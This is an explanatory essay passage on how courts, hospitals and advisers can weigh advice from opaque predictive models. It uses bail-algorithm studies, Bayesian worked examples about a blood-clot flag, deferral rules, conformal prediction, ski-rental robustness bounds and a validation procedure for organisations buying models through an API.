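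Bail decisions are a better test of accuracy, because in some places the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied judges under such a law who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They estimated that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Like the estimates by Kleinberg and colleagues, these figures depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

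A randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave the judge the nine-factor public-safety assessment in randomly selected cases. This had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In a follow-up analysis, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them less accurate. The judge's freedom to override the score therefore seems to have helped in this court.

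The two bail studies concern different courts and different algorithms, so they do not contradict each other. A court that wants to know whether its judges should override a score has to examine its own overrides. The public-safety assessment is fully readable, and Virginia's score is a points worksheet. Neither clearly improved decisions, so a readable score is not enough to make judges decide better. But neither study included judges who used an opaque score, so the studies cannot show whether an opaque score would have led to worse decisions.

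### College advisers

College advisers can learn things about a student that the college's database doesn't include. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 students got intensive advising and 517 got the usual kind. Advisers in the intensive programme used software that predicted which students were at risk, but decided for themselves what to do. After six years, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher in the intensive group. There was no significant benefit at any of the ten other institutions in the trial.

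Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know whether the advisers' own judgment had contributed. They tested whether, among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, the advisers' actions were still related to how the students later did. If they were not, the advisers could not have been using any helpful knowledge beyond that data. The study found a relationship for five kinds of action, which made up about two thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

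Passing the test does not prove that the advisers' judgment helped. An adviser may recognise that a student is in trouble and then recommend something useless. Schechtman and colleagues show that data of this kind cannot establish whether advisers' judgment helped. The trial also compared whole programmes, so it did not measure whether departing from the software's predictions helped or hurt.

None of these field studies gave professionals the same predictions while varying whether they could read the model. A court could do this by giving judges the score in every case but showing the points table behind it in only a randomly chosen half. A hospital could run a similar trial with an explainable boosting machine. Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on readability itself comes from laypeople estimating apartment prices, which may not apply to professionals making high-stakes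 decisions.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Institutions usually show a model's advice in every case, even when people would do better without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. People's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made their final answer worse.

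Noti and Chen therefore built a system that shows the advice only in some cases. A person first estimates how likely a defendant is to break the conditions of release before trial. A second model then uses the defendant's record and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm's estimate is more accurate than the person's. If so, the person sees the algorithm's estimate and may revise their own; otherwise, their first estimate stands. Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 estimates that people had made without advice in an earlier experiment.

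In a test of the system, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 real defendants whose behaviour after release was already known. Each answer scored 1 − error², so an estimate of 30% risk for a defendant who kept to the release conditions scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| When people saw the advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
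| When the second model predicted that it would help (37% of cases) | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

The selective system worked better than constant advice, and people using it did about as well as the algorithm alone. The algorithm scored about 0.80 on this measure and did slightly worse than those people on another. The last row is an upper limit, because no real system can always predict which estimate will be more accurate. The second model predicted this correctly 74% of the time.

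Showing advice less often may also have helped. People who saw it only when it was likely to help moved about 80% of the way towards it on average, compared with about 30% for those who always saw it. Even among people who got advice at random, those who got it less often followed it more closely. Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm, which never gave a risk of zero. Without advice, people gave a zero in about 10% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. People who always saw the advice almost stopped giving zeros, while those who saw it selectively continued.

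Selective advice improved the average score, but it also led people to rate more of the defendants who broke their conditions as low-risk. If every risk above 30% counts as high, people with selective advice made this mistake for 51% of those defendants, compared with 42% under constant advice. They wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their conditions as high-risk, compared with 38%. A court that cares most about preventing crimes before trial might therefore prefer constant advice.

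The second model is a random forest, so it is a black box. Participants in the experiment made better predictions with this additional model, which they could not read, because it withheld advice that would probably have misled them. But they were laypeople whose answers affected nobody, and a judge might object to a system that conceals a risk score. A court trying this would also have to record its judges' own estimates before they saw any advice, because the second model uses those estimates to learn where the judges are already more accurate than the algorithm.

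## How a decision-maker should use advice that cannot be inspected

In experiments, people often give a model's advice too much or too little weight. Probability theory provides a standard for the right weight, which a decision-maker can apply even to a model that nobody can inspect, provided that someone has measured how often the model is right. The standard is harder to apply when she also has her own evidence and does not know whether the model has already used it.

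### What a flag is worth

Suppose a hospital subscribes to a model that flags patients who may have a blood clot in the lung. Ruth arrives with chest pain and shortness of breath, and 10% of patients like her have a clot. In the hospital's own tests, the model flagged 80% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without one. Of 1,000 patients like Ruth, 100 have a clot, and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900. So 80 of the 170 flagged patients have a clot, and a flag raises the probability that Ruth has one from 10% to 47%. If the model doesn't flag her, the probability falls to about 2%.

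The same calculation is shorter with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after a flag = odds before × (80% ÷ 10%).

Ruth's odds of a clot go from 1:9 to 8:9, which is again a 47% risk. The doctor doesn't need to know how the model works, only its two rates on patients like hers and how common clots are among them. On a ward where only 1% of patients have a clot, the same flag would mean a risk of 7.5%.

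### When the risk is high enough to act

The scan that would settle the matter takes hours, so the doctor has to decide whether to start blood thinners now. If there is a clot, waiting does harm *M*. If there is none, the drug does harm *U*, because it can cause bleeding. With a risk *p*, treating is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *U* < *p* × *M*, which means *p* > *U* ÷ (*U* + *M*).

Suppose that, for most patients, waiting with a clot is four times as bad as an unnecessary dose. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, and a flag is enough to justify treatment. But Ruth had a bleeding ulcer last year. If an unnecessary dose is 1.5 times as bad for her as waiting with a clot, her threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, and a flag alone is not enough.

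A model that outputs "treat" instead of a risk estimate has a threshold of this kind built in, and the buyer may never learn what it is. Hospitals should therefore ask for the estimate and set the threshold themselves, with the patient.

### Evidence the model may already have counted

The doctor notices that Ruth's left leg is swollen. Suppose that swelling triples the odds of a clot. If the model did not use this fact, the odds rise from 8:9 to 24:9, and the risk rises from 47% to 73%. If the model's input included a nurse's notes about the leg and the flag already reflects the swelling, the risk stays at 47%. The doctor cannot tell which figure is right because the model cannot be inspected.

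| What the doctor knows | Risk | Most patients (threshold 20%) | Ruth (threshold 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen leg, before seeing the model's output | 25% | treat | wait |
| Flag only | 47% | treat | wait |
| Flag and leg, if the flag already reflects the leg | 47% | treat | wait |
| Flag and leg, if the model did not use the leg | 73% | treat | treat |

For most patients, the uncertainty makes no difference, because both figures are above their threshold of 20%. It matters for Ruth because her threshold lies between the two figures. A hospital can therefore accept a good deal of opacity in clear cases, but should worry about it when the uncertainty could change the decision.

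The difference can be much larger when a disease is rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Two flags raise that chance to 83% if the doctor and the AI rely on independent evidence, but leave it at 6.5% if both are responding to the same shadow on an X-ray.

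Their paper also models a doctor who always treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that she already has, and let the precision of an estimate be 1 divided by the variance of its error. Their formulas imply that the AI makes her estimates worse if

AI's precision < (2λ − 1) × precision of the doctor alone.

If she already has half of the AI's information or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so she gains from the advice even if she double counts. If she has 80% of it, double counting leaves her worse off unless the AI is at least 60% as precise as she is. The benefit of a stronger model can outweigh the harm from double counting. But Amin and colleagues argue that λ tends to stay the same as models improve, because when a model uses more facts from the same kinds of records, the mix of facts that are new and familiar to the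 doctor stays roughly constant.

### The missing charge in COMPAS

Judges who use COMPAS face the same problem as the doctor. The score does not take the defendant's current charge into account. Rudin and colleagues found a man in the Broward County data who was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier offences and received a 1, the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to factor in the current charge themselves, but Rudin suspects many do not know the score omits it. A judge who assumes the score includes the kidnapping will take the 1 to mean that the man is low-risk despite it.

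Judges can make the opposite mistake with age. COMPAS scores depend heavily on age, so a judge who raises her risk estimate further because a defendant is 19 counts his youth twice.

If COMPAS were readable, the judge would see that the score includes age but not the charge. She would still not know how much to raise the score for a kidnapping charge, because that depends on how often people facing such charges go on to offend. The charge may add little to what the criminal record already predicts, but a judge who knows it is missing can ask whether it matters.

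### Finding out what the model has used

In easy cases, a list of a model's inputs shows whether its advice already accounts for a piece of evidence. If the clot model receives only blood pressure, heart rate and age, the swollen leg is probably new evidence. If its inputs include the nurses' notes, the flag may already reflect the swelling, though the list does not show how much weight the swelling received. Such a list reveals very little to competitors. A court could state on every COMPAS report that the score does not use the current charge, without Northpointe having to disclose any weights.

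A hospital that uses a general language model through an API knows most of the inputs, because it writes the request. It could leave out what doctors find when they examine the patient, so that the doctors know the model's advice doesn't account for those findings and that they need to add them. This would lose some accuracy if the model would have used the findings better than the doctors do.

The hospital can answer the question from its own records, without the provider's help. Scans eventually show who had a clot, so the hospital can check how many earlier flagged patients with swollen legs had one. If 36 of 50 did (72%), doctors should treat a swollen leg as further evidence on top of the flag, but not if only 24 did (48%). With 50 patients, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, just small enough to tell 47% from 73%.

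Many facts are too rare for this, so the hospital also needs to check whether doctors' overrides help in general. That check has to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake, not just count how often the doctors are right. Suppose doctors left 50 flagged patients untreated, all with the usual 20% treatment threshold, and 12 of them had a clot. The doctors were right about the other 38, or 76%. But if an unnecessary dose counts as one unit of harm, a 20% threshold implies that a delayed treatment counts as four. The 12 delays therefore caused 48 units of harm, whereas treating everyone would have caused 38. At this threshold, overrides have to be right more than 80% of the time to reduce harm overall.

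The calculation works because every patient gets a scan. A court, by contrast, never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. College advisers change the outcome they are trying to predict, so although Schechtman and colleagues found signs that advisers used additional information, they could not show that it helped students.

### An expert to follow or a peer to argue with

Philosophers have discussed much the same problem as a question about authority. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. The argument is that if a model has a better track record than a doctor, she will tend to be less accurate when she mixes its answer with her own reasons than when she simply adopts it.

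Deferring completely is a mistake if the doctor has information that the model lacks. If the model missed Ruth's leg, a doctor who defers completely stays at 47% when her evidence justifies 73%. The argument for deferring is better as practical advice for people who combine evidence badly, and experiments on reliance suggest that many do.

Lange prefers to treat the output as one strong reason among others. Users should defer to the system by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the system's validated area, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition is the relevant one for Ruth's doctor, but she cannot tell whether it applies without a list of the system's inputs.

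Other philosophers dispute whether a model can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy does not give AI systems genuine expertise, and rejects the idea that people therefore have a duty to rely on them. Ruth's doctor does not need to settle this question. She should believe a thermometer that has proved accurate, even though it is not an expert.

One option is to treat the model as a peer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a case from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. When two equally competent people disagree, some philosophers think that each should move towards the other's view, and others think that each may stand firm. The dermatologist could compare reasons with another doctor, but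 not with an opaque algorithm. Grote and Berens do not settle which view is right. They conclude that a decision to defer lacks proper support while algorithms are opaque and often overconfident, because the doctor cannot judge how far to trust them. They allow that deferring might seem reasonable, since developers have probably trained the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes averaging the doctor's and the algorithm's probabilities by adding them for each diagnosis and rescaling the totals to 100%. For Ruth, the doctor's estimate from the leg is 25% and the flag indicates 47%, so the average is 36%. But the right answer is 47% if the model used the leg and 73% if it did not. The average is too low in both cases because the doctor's 25% pulls it below the flag's 47%, even though the swollen leg is evidence for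 a clot. Averaging makes more sense when two estimates rest on the same evidence and differ only through error.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule, whether it favours the machine or the doctor. Their example is a 75-year-old with a small clot, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary system recommends a full course of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather monitor the patient, who is afraid of another bleed. The doctor might reasonably choose a short course, which neither had proposed. Much of this disagreement is about how much risk justifies treatment, not how high the risk is. Even if the system is right about the clot, it should not decide how much the patient should fear a bleed.

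They also criticise a proposal by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who would call in a second doctor whenever the first and the AI disagree. Treatment for a clot cannot always wait for a second opinion, and the second doctor may propose a third option. The rule also provides no check when the doctor and the AI agree, although their agreement means little if both relied on the same evidence.

### Who stays responsible

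According to the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, most writers hold that the doctor remains responsible for a decision made with AI. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* stresses that nobody can hold a model to account as they could a colleague. A model therefore cannot take over the doctor's responsibility.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules do not specify when overriding is appropriate, so staff may overrule a reliable system because they dislike algorithms.

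Responsibility should depend on what each party could have known. The doctor is responsible for how she used the flag, but she can hardly be blamed for counting the leg twice as evidence if the hospital never told her what information the model receives. The hospital is responsible for choosing and testing the model and for informing its staff. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of its claims about the model and for changes it made without notice.

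Doctors may also follow a model mainly to protect themselves, because a mistake looks worse if they overruled the model than if they followed it. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by judging decisions on the evidence available at the time. A doctor who waits when the risk is 47% and the agreed threshold is 60% has decided correctly, even if the scan then shows a clot.

### Letting the record decide who decides

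Instead of asking a person to weigh the advice each time, an institution can divide the cases in advance. Under a deferral rule, the model decides a case with features *x* if

model's expected error given *x* < person's expected error given *x*,

and otherwise a person does. If some errors are worse than others, expected harm takes the place of expected error, and the institution can also add the cost of the person's time.

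Suppose a model misreads 5% of scans from patients who aren't pregnant but 20% of scans from pregnant patients, who were rare in its training data. Doctors misread 8% of scans from the first group and 10% from the second. If a tenth of the scans are from pregnant patients, doctors alone misread 8.2% of all scans and the model alone misreads 6.5%. If the hospital has doctors read the pregnant patients' scans and the model read the rest, the error rate falls to 5.5%.

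A hospital can divide cases between a model and a person without understanding the model, but it needs to know the error rates of both for each kind of patient, and an update can change the model's. In these methods, as Amin and colleagues describe them, the person who receives a case does not see the model's output. This prevents double counting but also discards any useful information in that output. Where the law reserves a decision for a person, as with bail, a court could use the same kind of rule only to decide when to show the model's advice, as in Noti and Chen's experiment.

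A prediction set gives the decision-maker a shortlist instead of a single answer. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that returns a probability for each possible answer. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be on the list for at least 90% of patients, and knows the diagnoses of 99 past patients.

1. For each past patient, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
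2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the model gives a clot 50%, pneumonia 30%, heart failure 16% and a strained muscle 4%, the doctor sees the first three. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the list includes the right diagnosis in 90 of them. This 90% guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists are longer, which is a useful warning.

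However, the 90% is an average over all patients. The list could include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in the majority but only 45% of those in a minority that makes up a tenth of all patients. An unannounced model update also voids the guarantee until the hospital repeats the calculation. In addition, most API providers do not return the probabilities that the method normally uses.

### Measuring what the advice adds

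An institution that wants people to keep deciding should ask how much a model adds to what they already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a team that includes Jessica Hullman, define this as

value of the advice = *R*(people's decisions and the advice) − *R*(people's decisions alone),

where *R* is the best average result that an ideal reasoner could achieve with that information.

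For the clot model, suppose the doctors' own judgment puts all 1,000 patients at 10%, and that the usual treatment threshold of 20% applies. Without the model, the best policy is to treat nobody, which leads to 100 delays and causes 400 units of harm. With the model, the hospital treats everyone it flags, which leads to 20 delays and 90 unnecessary doses and causes 170 units of harm. The flags therefore prevent 230 units of harm. For patients with Ruth's threshold of 60%, the same flags are worth nothing on their own, because a flagged patient's 47% chance of a clot is still too low to justify treatment.

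A hospital can estimate the value of a model's advice from real records. The doctors must record their decisions before they see the advice. The hospital then fits one program that predicts outcomes from those decisions alone and another that also uses the model's output, and compares how well the best decisions based on each would have turned out.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure on 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They used two AI models with nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One was also given two additional facts about each house, which the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. By the measure, this model's advice was worth more than twice as much to the participants as the other's, but it reduced their average error only slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. When the researchers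 also highlighted the facts that had given this model information people lacked, the error fell by 6.9 points.

The measure shows how much people could gain from advice, but they may gain far less. In data on fake videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the predictions contained only about 30%.

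### Advice of unknown quality

All these methods need a track record. When there is none, a decision-maker can still limit the harm that bad advice could do. Computer scientists study this with a problem called ski rental, in which someone must decide whether to rent equipment by the day or buy it, without knowing how long she will need it.

Suppose a hospital can rent a scanner for €1,000 a week or buy it for €100,000. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 weeks and buy at the start of week 100. In the worst case, the need ends just after the purchase, and the hospital has spent €199,000 when €100,000 would have been enough. The rule therefore never costs more than twice as much as the best possible choice.

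Now an opaque service forecasts how long the hospital will need the scanner. If the hospital simply obeys, it does perfectly whenever the forecast is right. But if it keeps renting on a forecast of 50 weeks and the need lasts 1,000, it pays ten times too much, and there is no limit to how much worse this can get. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, found a rule that avoids this. The hospital picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a lower number means more trust. With a purchase price of *b* weeks' rent, it buys

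- at the start of week λ*b* if the forecast is *b* weeks or longer;
- at the start of week *b*/λ if the forecast is shorter.

With λ at one half, a long forecast means buying in week 50 instead of week 100. If the forecast is right, the hospital pays for 49 weeks and the scanner, which is 149 instead of 100. If the need ends in week 50 after all, it has paid 149 when 50 would have been enough. A short forecast means waiting until week 200. That costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, and 299 instead of 100 if it is badly wrong. So the hospital pays at most 1.5 times the best possible cost when the advice is right, and at most 3 times when it is wrong. In general, the limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ:

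| λ | Most it can cost if the forecast is right | Most it can cost if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore the forecast) | 2 times the best | 2 times |
| 1/2 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 1/4 | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| close to 0 (obey the forecast) | hardly more than the best | no limit |

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proved that no fixed rule can improve one limit without worsening the other. Choosing the week of purchase at random, with carefully set probabilities, does better on average. With λ at one half and a price of 100 weeks' rent, the limits on the expected cost are about 1.3 and 2.6 times the lowest possible cost.

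The trade-off remains even when a forecast includes probabilities. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies forecasts that give a probability for each possible length of time. Any rule that comes within about √*b* of the lowest expected cost when those probabilities are right must risk an extra cost on the order of *b* log *b* when they are wrong.

The exact figures apply only to choices between a small repeated cost and a large single one, so they don't apply to a missed clot. But the approach also applies to other untested advice. The hospital uses the forecast to move the date of a costly step, by an amount chosen in advance, but never to cancel the step. Once the hospital has seen enough forecasts to know how often they are right, it can go back to calculating probabilities.

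### A procedure for buyers

An organisation that buys access to a model through an API cannot inspect the model, but it can decide what to send, what to record and when to stop using it. The clot model shows why each of these decisions matters.

1. Compare the model with an interpretable one, such as a points table or an explainable boosting machine, on the same past cases and with equal care in tuning. Rudin would have companies report such comparisons, but a buyer can run its own. If the readable model does about as well, doctors can see whether it uses the swollen leg.

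2. Validate the model on recent local cases, including enough from each important group. A provider's figures may not hold elsewhere. If the model flags 20% of this hospital's patients without a clot instead of 10%, a flag means a risk of 31%, not 47%. The 3/*n* rule gives the number of cases needed to rule out a rare failure.

3. Fix the version. The hospital should request a dated version, keep its own instructions and settings unchanged, and have the contract require notice before the provider withdraws that version. The validation applies only to the combination that the hospital tested.

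4. Rerun the tests on a schedule and after every announced change, because a fixed name does not prove that the model behind it is the same. Each test should run several times, since Chishti and colleagues found that a model can pass in one run and fail in the next.

5. Log the request, the output, the version name and the time, along with the doctor's estimate before she saw the output, her decision, her reason for any override and what the scan showed. The request is necessary to explain a decision later, and the first estimate to measure what the advice adds. Without the scan results, nobody can tell whether overrides help. These logs contain medical records and need the same protection.

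6. Give the people affected a way to appeal to someone who can see the data and change the decision. A model that is accurate on average can still have the wrong facts about one person, and she may be the only one who notices. Several similar appeals may also reveal a fault that the tests did not cover.

7. Keep a fallback that staff practise using, such as the readable model from the first step. The provider may have an outage, retire the version or fail a test, and a hospital that cannot work without the model will be tempted to go on using it regardless.

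8. Before the first patient, write down what result would end its use, and who has the authority to end it. The hospital could keep a test set of 100 patients with confirmed clots and stop if the model flags fewer than 70. If the model still detects 80% of clots, a test on 100 new cases has less than a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake. If the rate has fallen to 60%, the test will catch this about 97% of the time. Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their own limits by intuition, and warn that strict limits cause false alarms while loose ones hide real faults. It is easier to choose a limit fairly before the hospital has paid for the model, because afterwards the people who chose it will have reasons to explain a bad result away.
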